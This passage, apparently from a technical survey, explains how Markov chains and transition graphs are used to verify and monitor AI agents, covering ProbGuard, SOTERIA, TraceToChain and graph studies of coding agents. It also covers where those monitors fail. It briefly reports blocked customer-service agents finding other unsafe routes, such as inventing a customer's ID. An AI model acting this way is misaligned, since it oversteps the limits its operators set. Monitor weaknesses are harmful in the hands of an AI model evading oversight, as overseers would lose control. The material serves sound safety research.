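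Such a chain must include the next states of every action the agent might take, so it loses some of its size advantage. Gross and colleagues could not build one because the software they used to run the language models did not provide next-word probabilities.

COOL-MC can also allow several actions when the tester can't determine a single one. For a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge, for example, it can group fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 and allow any action the network would choose at one of them. Storm then computes the best and worst probabilities instead of a single number.

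The weight-writing study avoids having to query a language model in every state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, two much larger models, each wrote nine small networks for Frozen Lake, the taxi and the stock market. COOL-MC then checked the networks, and all 18 achieved the best possible probability. These checks do not verify how the language models themselves behave as agents.

Gross also measured how often each network chose an optimal action across all the states of the model. Two taxi networks did so in 39 percent of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the outcome from the starting position. Another network chose optimally in 98.4 percent of states but had probability 0 of meeting its requirement, which was to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. After Gross returned the failed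 check to the language model, one revision of the weights raised the probability to 1.

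## Markov chains learned from language-model agents

COOL-MC needs a complete model of the environment, and nobody has one for a robot in a kitchen, a large software project or the open web. Testers of language-model agents in these settings have to go back to building the Markov chain by counting transitions in recorded runs. Researchers have also begun to use these chains to supervise agents while they work. A program identifies the agent's current state, looks up the probability that the run will go wrong, and intervenes if that probability is too high.

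### From counts to a warning

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) introduced a monitor of this kind in *ProbGuard*. Their main example is a household agent that puts water on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. The safety rule is that the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each action is harmless on its own, so a monitor that only reacts to violations would detect nothing until the ten minutes were over.

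The chain takes four steps to build:

1. Experts write predicates for the safety rule. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.
2. A program turns each recorded step into an abstract state, which is simply the list of true and false values.
3. The program counts the transitions and smooths the counts, but only for transitions that the experts consider possible.
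4. PRISM, which is a model checker as well as a language, computes the probability that a run from each state never reaches an unsafe one.

The smoothed probability of going from state s_i to state s_j is

P(s_j|s_i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of recorded transitions from s_i to s_j, n_i is the number of all recorded transitions out of s_i, and k_i is the number of possible ones. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero. A car that has crashed, for example, can't go on to reach its destination.

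In the stove example, the edge from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on" has a probability of 31/184, or 16.85 percent. Smoothing hardly matters in a state visited this often. If 31 and 184 are raw counts and three transitions are possible, the smoothed value is 32/187, or 17.1 percent. But if the agent has visited a state with three possible transitions only twice, each transition it hasn't made gets a probability of 1/5. Dangerous states are often rare, so much of their computed risk may come from smoothing, which can cause false alarms.

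The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.7 and otherwise walks out. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays away too long. Solving the same kind of equations as for the robot beside the pit gives a probability of staying safe of 0.92 from inside the kitchen and 0.74 from outside. With θ at 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent leaves. With θ at 0.7, it does not intervene before the agent has stayed away too long.

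This calculation has no time limit, so the chain needs a state in which the task ends safely. Without one, an agent that cooked forever and kept walking out would eventually break the rule, so its computed chance of staying safe would be zero.

ProbGuard can respond to a warning either by halting the run or by adding a message to the agent's prompt that gives the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition. After a message, the agent still chooses its next action.

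### Halting and re-prompting a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned a Markov chain for each task from 30 recorded runs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Cut in unsafe runs | Cut in completed tasks |
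| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | n/a | 40.63% | 59.38% | n/a | n/a |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Halting runs at random would cut unsafe runs and completed tasks by about the same share. The strictest halting setting does only somewhat better, because most of its safety comes from stopping nearly every run. The advantage over random halting is largest at a threshold of 0.7, but even there the agent loses two thirds of its completed tasks.

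Re-prompting gives a much better trade-off. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the chain, because the added message also reminds the agent of the safety rule. The experiment didn't include a useful comparison, an agent that gets the same reminder at random moments. The chain also describes an agent that has received no warnings. ProbGuard doesn't update it during a run, so its predictions may be less accurate after the first warning.

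At the unmonitored rate, about 12 of the 30 runs used to learn the chain for each task would be unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Wang and colleagues also ran the model at temperature zero, which makes it pick the most probable next word almost every time. The 30 runs of a task may therefore be nearly identical and reveal fewer transitions than varied runs would.

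### Warnings while driving

The second test used Apollo, a driving platform that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and has no language model. Wang and colleagues included Apollo because ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states and makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions.

Many traffic rules have deadlines. For example, when the light is green and the way is clear, the car has to start moving within ten seconds. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so missing the deadline becomes another unsafe state the chain can reach.

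Wang and colleagues again used 30 recorded runs per scenario. The table gives the average seconds between the first warning and the violation in seven scenarios, then the false-alarm rate on separate safe runs.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
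| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe scenarios | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The paper's abstract mentions warnings of up to 38.66 seconds, but at the threshold that produced them, 0.7, every safe scenario also set off an alarm. A monitor that sounded an alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings. At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds. Three of the seven warnings at that setting came less than a second before the violation. The shortest was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to compute a probability.

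Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard set to 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so these warning times can't show which monitor is better.

In scenario 3, a difficult left turn, ProbGuard estimates a 47.15 percent risk of collision when the car is moving slowly and nobody with priority is ahead. The estimate rises to 56.78 percent when a vehicle with priority is ahead. Wang and colleagues call these estimates well calibrated. Checking that would require starting many new runs from each state and counting the collisions, but the paper reports no such counts.

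### How many runs the guarantee needs

ProbGuard comes with a proof that its chain is accurate if it has enough data. Wang and colleagues allow an error of at most 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. This means that if many testers each recorded enough runs and built a chain, at least 95 percent of them would compute a probability of staying safe within 10 points of the true one.

The amount of data needed depends on how much the chain magnifies small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose a state leads back to itself 99.9 percent of the time, to safety 0.06 percent of the time and to danger 0.04 percent of the time. A run from that state has a 40 percent chance of ending in danger. If a tester swapped the two small probabilities, each would be off by only 0.02 percentage points, but the computed risk would be 60 percent.

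Household tasks mostly move forward, from picking something up to opening a cupboard and putting it away, so errors grow less. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs. The car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the full guarantee is impractical for driving. For that case they dropped the smoothing and used a weaker guarantee, which covers only the probability that the monitor checks and needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. Without smoothing, the chain gives zero probability to any transition missing from the recorded runs.

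Both experiments used 30 runs, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the reported results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to know whether the monitor was useful with little data. With 30 runs, a measured rate of 40 percent has a margin of about 18 points in either direction, and a danger that arises in 2 percent of runs has a 55 percent chance of not appearing at all.

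More runs would not fix poorly chosen predicates, and Wang and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't cover this problem. Suppose the stove predicates omit whether the agent has received a second task. If the risk is 5 percent without a second task and 50 percent with one, and a fifth of the visits to a state involve a second task, the chain will give that state a risk of 14 percent. With more data, the chain would estimate this misleading average more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

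A partial safeguard is to test the chain on runs that were not used to fit it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that does this. It groups an agent's steps automatically, fits a chain to half of the runs, and uses the chain to predict what share of the other half will succeed within any given number of steps. It also tests whether the chain would predict better if each transition also depended on one more earlier state. In controlled simulations, the largest error in the predicted success rate across seven sets of runs was 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on recordings from real coding and customer-service benchmarks to future work.

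### What graphs of coding and web agents reveal about failure

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) draws graphs from large collections of real recordings. Its twelve public datasets include runs of coding, web, desktop and customer-service agents. Apart from a start node, each node stands for the type of action the agent took last, such as searching, editing or running code, so the graphs have only 7 to 43 nodes. A node doesn't record what a search found or whether an edit broke the program.

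Almost every step in new runs followed an edge already in the graph. This was equally true of successes and failures, so a program that checked only whether a run stayed on the graph could predict failure no better than chance. Successful and failed runs differed in how often the agent visited each node and what happened there. In failed runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs, the agent was less likely to reach the point of submitting a fix. It also visited fewer different nodes, wrote longer edits and made more editing errors.

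Cho and colleagues measured how well a program predicts failure by the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing would score 50 percent. A program that used measurements at each node scored 79.9 percent for SWE-agent, 90.3 percent for WebArena (a set of web tasks), and 94.1 percent for customer service in telecoms.

The edges contributed little of this. One program compared how likely a SWE-agent run was under a chain built from successful runs and under one built from failed runs, much as Zahavy and colleagues did for Atari games. It scored only 62.6 percent, while measurements at each node scored 81.3 percent in the same evaluation. The node measurements had only a small advantage over features that need no graph, such as a run's length and mix of actions, which scored 79.3 percent in a matched test.

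The graph of SWE-agent's successful runs had 9 nodes, and the graph of its failed runs had 25. Cho and colleagues describe the failures as chaotic exploration. But 84.3 percent of the runs failed, so the failure graph probably included about five times as many runs, which gave rare commands more chances to appear. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of successful and failed runs.

They also built a monitor that flags a run when the agent keeps returning to the same few nodes. On average, it fired about a third of the way through a SWE-agent run. It caught 95.5 percent of failures, and 85.9 percent of the runs it flagged did fail, which is only slightly above the agent's overall failure rate of about 84.3 percent. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would flag roughly 805 of the 843 failures and 132 of the 157 successes, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would lose 84 percent of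 the successful ones. Cho and colleagues report that flagging every run would score slightly higher than the monitor on F1, a common measure that combines the two percentages.

They also found that, on three customer-service tests, a single graph fitted the runs of four language models perfectly. This is unsurprising, because the graph included transitions from all four. The separate graphs for each model shared 80 to 92 percent of their main transitions, which is stronger evidence that the models behave similarly. The tools and the task seem to determine most of the graph, so a tester who relied on its shape might not notice that a developer had replaced the model.

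*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept more detail by drawing a separate graph, called a Graphectory, for each run. Each node is a specific action, such as viewing a particular file, and repeating an action leads back to its existing node. Each action also has a label for whether it locates the fault, changes the code or checks the change. The edges have no probabilities because each graph records a single run. Liu and colleagues drew 4,000 graphs for two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four language models. A later tool, *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), lets people inspect the graphs in a browser.

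When an agent failed to fix an issue, its graph was usually larger and had more edges back to earlier actions. Successful agents more often went from locating the fault to changing the code and then checking the change. Size alone is a poor sign of failure, however, because graphs were also larger for harder issues and stronger language models.

The graphs also revealed poor practice in successful runs. Two versions of SWE-agent produced nearly the same fix for an issue in Django, a web framework, so a tester who looked only at the outcome would have rated the runs as equal. One version took 15 steps and repeated a failed edit twice, while the other took nine and submitted its fix without validating it. Neither ran the existing tests to check that the fix hadn't broken something else.

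Liu and colleagues then built the graphs while SWE-agent was running. When their program detected a problem such as repetition, it sent the agent a message and sometimes undid its recent steps. They tried this on 86 cases that had gone badly in several earlier attempts, so luck is a less likely explanation for any improvement. The problem patterns disappeared in 94.1 percent of cases. The rate of solved issues rose by 11.9 percent on average, which is better evidence that the program helped, because it was designed to remove those patterns.

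### Graphs imposed in advance

These graphs all describe what an agent has done. A developer can instead draw a graph of what the agent is allowed to do and check it before the agent starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. One of those studies introduced AgentProof, which checks the workflow graphs that developers write to connect models and tools. Of 18 such workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a policy on human checkpoints. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. However, it needs a finished graph, and most deployed agents decide on their steps as they go.

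*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having a language model write a new graph for each task. The nodes are stages of the work and the edges are tool calls. Conditions on the edges determine which call may come next. Before the agent calls any tool, a verifier called Dafny checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's policy. In one example, an airline's policy requires the agent to check that no flight on a booking has already departed before it cancels the booking. The first plan omitted this check, so Dafny would reject it and send it back for repair.

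The agent might not follow a verified plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any tool call that would break a rule. He and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini and tested each version on 50 airline tasks.

| Version | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% |
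| Verified plan made from reusable parts | 12 | 50% |
| Same plan, with the monitor | 0 | 60% |

With reusable parts, 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier, but the agent committed 12 violations when it ran without the monitor. A tester who treated the plan as a graph of the agent's behaviour would have expected almost no violations.

With the monitor, Soteria had no violations on 207 tasks, whichever of four language models it used. This follows largely from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They wrote between 24 and 41 formulas for each of three benchmarks, which took a few hours per benchmark, and corrected some of them while auditing the results. A harmful action that no formula covers would pass the monitor and not count as a violation.

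Soteria's effect on task completion is more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 percent with the best alternative. He and colleagues conclude that agents need not give up usefulness for safety. Their results are less encouraging on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and terminals. Without guardrails, the same model completed 30.2 percent of these tasks, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent in total, all without a violation.

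Blocking can reduce task completion much more when the agent has no plan. In a study covered by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of customer-service agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. They often found another unsafe route, such as inventing a customer's ID. Soteria's plan shows a blocked agent which permitted steps remain, which may be why adding Soteria's monitor raised the success rate on the airline tasks. However, the two studies used different tasks and rules.

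Learned and imposed graphs are useful for different risks. An imposed graph can encode a known rule, such as an airline's requirement that an agent check a booking before cancelling it, and a monitor can enforce that rule without any probabilities. A learned graph is useful when the probability of a failure isn't known in advance, such as how likely an agent is to forget a pot on the stove, and a tester has to estimate it from runs. Both approaches depend on people to define what counts as unsafe.

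Only one of the 38 studies in the survey, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. Dantas and colleagues later found another that their search had missed, AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, and each of those seven is supported by only one or two studies. Soteria's evaluation doesn't supply the missing evidence on learned chains, because it compares Soteria with three other guardrails and an unguarded agent but not with ProbGuard.

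## Why a transition graph can mislead about a deep policy

A transition graph can fit an agent's recorded runs well and still lead to wrong conclusions about the agent. Five causes recur in the cases so far: nodes that merge dissimilar situations, transitions missing from the recordings, policies with memory, changes in the policy or its starting states, and reasoning inside the network that the graph doesn't show.

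The example of the robot beside the pit is small enough to work through each way a transition graph can mislead. The robot's true risk of falling is 2.4 percent from the start S or the corridor C, and 12.2 percent from the edge E.

### Merging unlike situations

Suppose the tester's predicates can't distinguish C from E, so both become one node, M. In an average run from S, the robot visits C 1.22 times and E 0.24 times, so five sixths of the visits to M are really visits to C. The merged edges average those from C (0.8 to the goal G, 0.2 to E) and from E (0.9 to C, 0.1 to the pit P), weighted by those visits:

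- M to G: 5/6 × 0.8, or 66.7 percent
- M to P: 1/6 × 0.1, or 1.7 percent
- M to M: 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.9, or 31.7 percent

Every run eventually leaves M for G or P, so the chance of ending in the pit is 1.67 / (1.67 + 66.7), or 2.4 percent. This is correct for a run from S, because edges weighted by visits preserve how often runs leave M for each destination. A tester who compared the merged graph with the failure rate of new runs from S would find nothing wrong. But the graph also gives 2.4 percent for a robot at E, where the true risk is five times as high, so a monitor that used the graph would raise no alarm there.

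The condition for exact merging, called lumpability, goes back to the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell in 1960. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains, the next node must depend only on the current node, and not on which of its states the process is in. For any two states s and s' in the same node, and for every node B,

Σ P(t|s) = Σ P(t|s'), summed over the states t in B

C and E fail this test because the agent moves to G with probability 0.8 from C and 0 from E. If the corridor had a left edge and a right edge, each with a 0.9 probability of leading back to C and a 0.1 probability of a fall, merging the two edges would be exact.

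Lumpability makes a merged graph correct but not necessarily useful. A single node holding all five states is lumpable, since every state moves to that node with probability 1. The tester therefore has to decide which states must stay apart, such as G and P, before looking for states to merge. Lumpability also ignores actions. If the robot stepped left at one edge and right at the other, the merged graph would still give the right risk but hide the difference in behaviour.

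The remedy in *The Critical Horizon* is to split nodes until the condition holds. This always works in principle, because a graph with one node per state meets it trivially, but it makes the graph larger. With counted edges, a tester can look for nodes to split by grouping a node's records by something the node leaves out, such as where the robot came from. When the robot has just arrived in M from S, it goes to G next 80 percent of the time and never falls. When it was already in M, it goes to G next 38 percent of the time and falls 5 percent of the time. A few dozen runs would usually reveal the gap between 80 and 38 percent. But each split leaves fewer records per node, so later splits are harder to justify.

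Deep policies seldom allow states to be merged exactly, so it matters how fast the resulting small errors add up. *R² Flow* (2026) proves that the error in the probabilities of a run's possible endings is at most the sum of the largest errors at each step. If a graph's largest error at each of 40 steps is 2 percentage points, such as giving 52 percent to an action that the agent takes 50 percent of the time, the bound is 80 percentage points.

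A standard inequality used by Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, is much tighter here. For the probability of any event in a run,

error ≤ √(D/2)

where D adds up the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities at each step. Predicting 52 percent instead of 50 gives a divergence of 0.0008, or 0.032 over 40 steps, so the error is at most 13 points.

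These bounds cover the worst case and can be very loose. For example, the merged graph gives a 66.7 percent chance of reaching the goal on the next step from E, when the true chance is zero, but its estimate of the risk for a run from S is exactly right.

### How far exact merging can go

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied the limits of exact merging for a related purpose. They ask how small a simulated world for testing agents before deployment can be if no agent, however capable, could distinguish it from the original. Their results concern how the environment responds to actions, not the policy or the network that computes it.

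One way to shrink a model is to merge two states if, for every action, both give the same probabilities for the next observation and the same total probability of moving to each group of states. This extends lumpability to include actions and observations. Merging this way never changes what an agent would experience, but it may not produce the smallest possible model.

For example, suppose a sign tells the agent which of two doors are unlocked: neither, the left, the right or both. The agent then tries one door and the run ends. The model needs four states after the sign, and none can be merged because no two behave alike. But the fourth state's probabilities can be calculated from those of the other three. For either door, the chance that it opens when both are unlocked equals the chance when only the left is unlocked, plus the chance when only the right is unlocked, minus the chance when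 neither is. For the left door, that is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

A model could therefore drop the "both" state and represent it as "left" plus "right" minus "neither". It would still give the correct probability of everything the agent can observe, with three states instead of four. However, a simulator can't put a run in the "neither" state with probability −1.

Rosas and colleagues show that models with negative weights can always be reduced to the minimum number of states. But nobody can sample paths through such a model, and its states no longer correspond to situations a person could recognise. This would defeat a tester's purpose in drawing a graph. Merging states that are only nearly alike keeps the probabilities ordinary but changes what the agent experiences. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate merging to future work, so a tester can't use their theorems to work out how much accuracy would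 be lost.

They also identify the smallest model that relies only on information from the past. It groups histories instead of states, putting two together if they give the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. Grouping histories can repair the merged robot graph. A robot that has just entered M from S must be at C. If it is still in M one step later, it must be at E, and a step after that it must be back at C. The histories therefore form two groups, depending on whether the robot has been in M for an odd or even number of steps. These groups correspond to C and E, so they restore the distinction without a new predicate. A real agent may need far more than two groups.

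Making a graph smaller can also make a failure harder to investigate. Rosas and colleagues describe models that run backward from a bad outcome to the situations likely to have preceded it, but not every model can do this without changing its predictions. Merging states also makes a backward search less specific. In the five-state graph, a fall always leads back to E, but in the merged graph it leads back only to M.

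### Transitions that never came up

ProbGuard's experiments used 30 runs per task. If each run from S has a 2.4 percent risk of a fall, the probability that 30 runs show no fall is 0.976³⁰, or about 48 percent. A tester who saw no fall would draw a graph with no edge into the pit and compute a risk of zero.

A tester needs 122 runs from S to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, but only 24 from E. After 30 safe runs from S, the tester can rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

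*StructRL* (2026), which builds graphs from an agent's replayed experience, sums up the problem as "unknown is not impossible". It distinguishes missing transitions from faulty merging, which occurred in PointMaze, one of its test environments. The two errors need different remedies, because more runs would not separate C from E in the merged graph, and better predicates would not add a pit edge that the recordings lack. *StructRL* also lists a third failure, in which the graph contains a step that the agent can't carry out reliably.

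Smoothing is the easiest remedy for missing transitions, but the result depends heavily on which transitions the tester allows. In one example, 30 runs from S include no falls and seven visits to E, each followed by a return to C. The table adds one imaginary observation to every allowed transition.

| Treatment of missing transitions | Computed risk from S |
| --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 0% |
| Smooth only the transitions in the true five-state graph | 2.8% |
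| Smooth every transition from S, C and E to any state | 8.2% |
| True risk | 2.4% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the broadest rule, which gives every state some chance of leading directly to success or failure. In this example, the rule gives S a 2.9 percent chance of leading straight into the pit. That transition is impossible, and 2.9 percent alone exceeds the true total risk. The narrower rule does well partly because it uses prior knowledge that E borders the pit, and partly by luck. Seven visits to E happen to give a fall from there an estimated probability of 1/9, close to the true 1/10.

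A tester should at least report how uncertain each edge is. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does so for seven agent frameworks, using chains based on public summaries of agent failures. The 95 percent interval for a typical transition was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest spanned 34 points. In one framework, the estimated chance of immediate success from a rarely visited waiting state was 5.7 percent, with an interval from 0.7 to 15.3 percent. But such an interval is calculated as if the nodes were right, so it would not show that C and E had been merged.

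The best remedy is to collect more runs where the counts are low, if a simulator can start there or a policy like CASTLE's can steer the environment there.

### Policies with memory

Transition counts also leave out an agent's memory, such as the transcript of earlier steps that a language model reads. For example, a version of the robot might step back carefully on its first visit to E, with a 10 percent chance of falling on that step, but hurry on later visits, with a 50 percent chance. Starting from S, its risk of eventually falling would be 4 percent. A graph built from a very large number of runs would give that figure correctly, but would put the risk from E at 20 percent on every visit. That is right for the first visit, but the true risk on later visits is 56 percent, and recording more runs would not correct the error.

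Merging can also make the behavior of an agent without memory appear to depend on history. The original robot ignores its past, but in the merged graph its next move from M depends on how long it has been there. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which merging makes the transitions depend on history, so no merged MDP can represent the original faithfully. For the same reason, Itkin warns that past observations can improve a prediction even if the agent has no memory. A tester who finds that history matters still has to determine whether the agent has memory or the nodes are too coarse.

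*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses two checks. The history check tests whether the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one, and the timing check compares the predicted and observed durations of successful runs. On 15 simulated datasets where the next step depended on both states, the history check rejected the chain based only on the current state every time, and the timing check never did. A graph can therefore predict how long successful runs take and still be wrong about which steps follow which. Neither check raised a false alarm on 30 simulated datasets where only the current state mattered.

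The history check looks back only one extra step. In the corridor that Nishimori and colleagues used, the agent has to remember which side the reward is on. If the corridor were long enough, the last two squares would be the same whichever side that was, so the check would find no effect of history. Pooling the counts also assumes that the agent behaves the same way early and late in a run. If it doesn't, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the recordings into segments before counting.

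Adding history to the nodes helps, but the number of possible nodes grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no predicates, there are 1,024 possible nodes. Recording the two previous situations in each node as well raises that to 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion. Most of these may never occur, but 600,000 recorded steps, the most available for the cooking-game graphs, would cover less than 0.06 percent of them even if every step produced a different node.

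More history doesn't always improve forecasts either. Itkin studied 9,455 recorded simulations in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement after hearing from their neighbours in a network. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then ran the models on their own to generate whole simulations.

Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings. Its benefit for group forecasts depended on whether only the questions were new or the network was new too. In early experiments, adding past opinions had opposite effects for agents based on two language models, Gemma and Qwen. A later test on 24 new statements did not confirm this difference for forecasts that started from the initial opinions. Past opinions did help forecasts for Qwen agents after three observed rounds, but a simpler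 two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than a network-based model.

These statistical models are surrogates rather than transition graphs, but a graph has the same problem when a tester uses it to generate long runs. Even if the graph predicts the next step well, the tester also has to compare complete generated runs with real ones.

A developer can instead limit what the agent remembers. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), a program extracts a few fields from each step and folds them into a compact state, which the agent reads in place of its full history. When the agent fails, a language model compares its run with that of an agent that had the full history and identifies what information was missing. With this design, the developer knows exactly what the agent carries forward from earlier steps, and a tester can use the compact state as a node in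 the transition graph.

The compact agent is a different agent from the full-history one. The method optimises the compact state for completing the task, with instructions not to copy the full-history agent's actions. A graph of the compact agent is useful if the operator deploys that agent, but it may be a poor guide to the full-history agent.

### New starting states and new versions

A graph built from recordings describes one version of a policy under one distribution of starting states. If an operator starts the robot at E, the merged graph built from runs that begin at S predicts 24 falls in 1,000 runs, but the robot will fall about 122 times. The table compares that graph with one built the same way from runs that begin at E.

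| Runs begin at | M to G | M to P | M to M | Computed risk of the pit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 66.7% | 1.7% | 31.7% | 2.4% |
| E | 37.9% | 5.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% |

The edges differ because M contains a larger share of visits to E when runs begin there, even though the robot and the corridor haven't changed. The unmerged graph doesn't have this problem, because the tester can read the risk at E from the same graph. Splitting faulty nodes therefore protects against a change in starting states if the recordings cover the new starts. Otherwise the tester has to record new runs.

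*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the reward lost when an agent learns from a model with merged states and then faces different starting states. One part of the bound covers the loss from merging, and the other covers poor estimates in situations that the training data didn't represent. Splitting nodes tends to reduce the first part but can increase the second, because a new situation is then more likely to fall in a node with little data.

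A new version of the policy is harder to handle, because retraining can change the agent's choices in any state. If the tester knows the environment's transition probabilities, only the agent's action choices need updating in the graph, and COOL-MC can rebuild the chain by querying the new network. If the graph was learned from recordings, the tester needs new runs for every version.

The number of runs needed to detect a change depends on where the tester starts them. Suppose an update doubles the robot's chance of falling at each visit to E from 10 to 20 percent, which raises the overall risk from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. A tester starting from S would need about 1,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 200 trials of each would be enough if the tester started at E and watched a single step, but the tester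 would have to suspect E already.

### The same graph for different reasons

Two robots could both step back at E, one because its distance sensor detects the drop and the other because it reacts to a dark patch on the floor. They would have the same transition graph in the original corridor, but if someone repainted the floor, the second robot might walk into the pit. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that policy graphs assume no particular internal model of the agent. This is why the method works on many kinds of agent, but it also means that the graph can't distinguish these two robots.

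*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* demonstrates the problem with exact graphs, so errors from merging or sampling cannot explain it. The researchers used Storm to find an optimal policy for a taxi that must complete five jobs, then trained 100 networks to copy it, varying only the random seed. Using COOL-MC, they found that 82 of the networks had identical Markov chains and completed all five jobs with probability 1.

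The researchers then ranked each network's inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected its output. If their table lists every network that shares its ranking with another, the 82 networks have 70 different rankings. This is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it sounds, because the 21 networks in the table have the same top five inputs and differ only in their order. Sensitivity to an input also differs from reliance on it. The flag that marks the end of the task ranks first for all 21 networks, although the taxi presumably has no decisions left once it is set.

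The results after a change of task are more convincing. The researchers took five networks with identical chains but different rankings and gave the taxi more jobs to complete. The table gives the probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
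| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice among their actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With seven jobs, network 2 always succeeded and network 1 always failed. A tester could not have used the five-job chain to tell which network to deploy. The experiment doesn't show that the networks' different input rankings caused these results, since the researchers did not test whether a ranking predicts how a network will perform with more jobs.

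The paper suggests combining the networks. With six or seven jobs, a majority vote did better than a randomly chosen network, but with eight it always failed, while the average network succeeded 4.6 percent of the time. The much better results in the last row of the table come from Storm, which used full knowledge of the environment to choose the best action at each state from those that at least one of the five networks proposed. They therefore don't show how well an agent would do choosing for itself. The combined model had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full one, so this is a way to find a good policy with less computation when the full model is too large to check, but it doesn't explain any of the five networks.

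To learn why a network acts as it does, a tester has to change something that should matter under one explanation but not another, such as the paint on the floor or the number of jobs, and then observe the policy again. A tester who can edit the network can also cut an input or disable a neuron. Each change requires new runs or a new chain, and rules out only the explanations that are inconsistent with the result.
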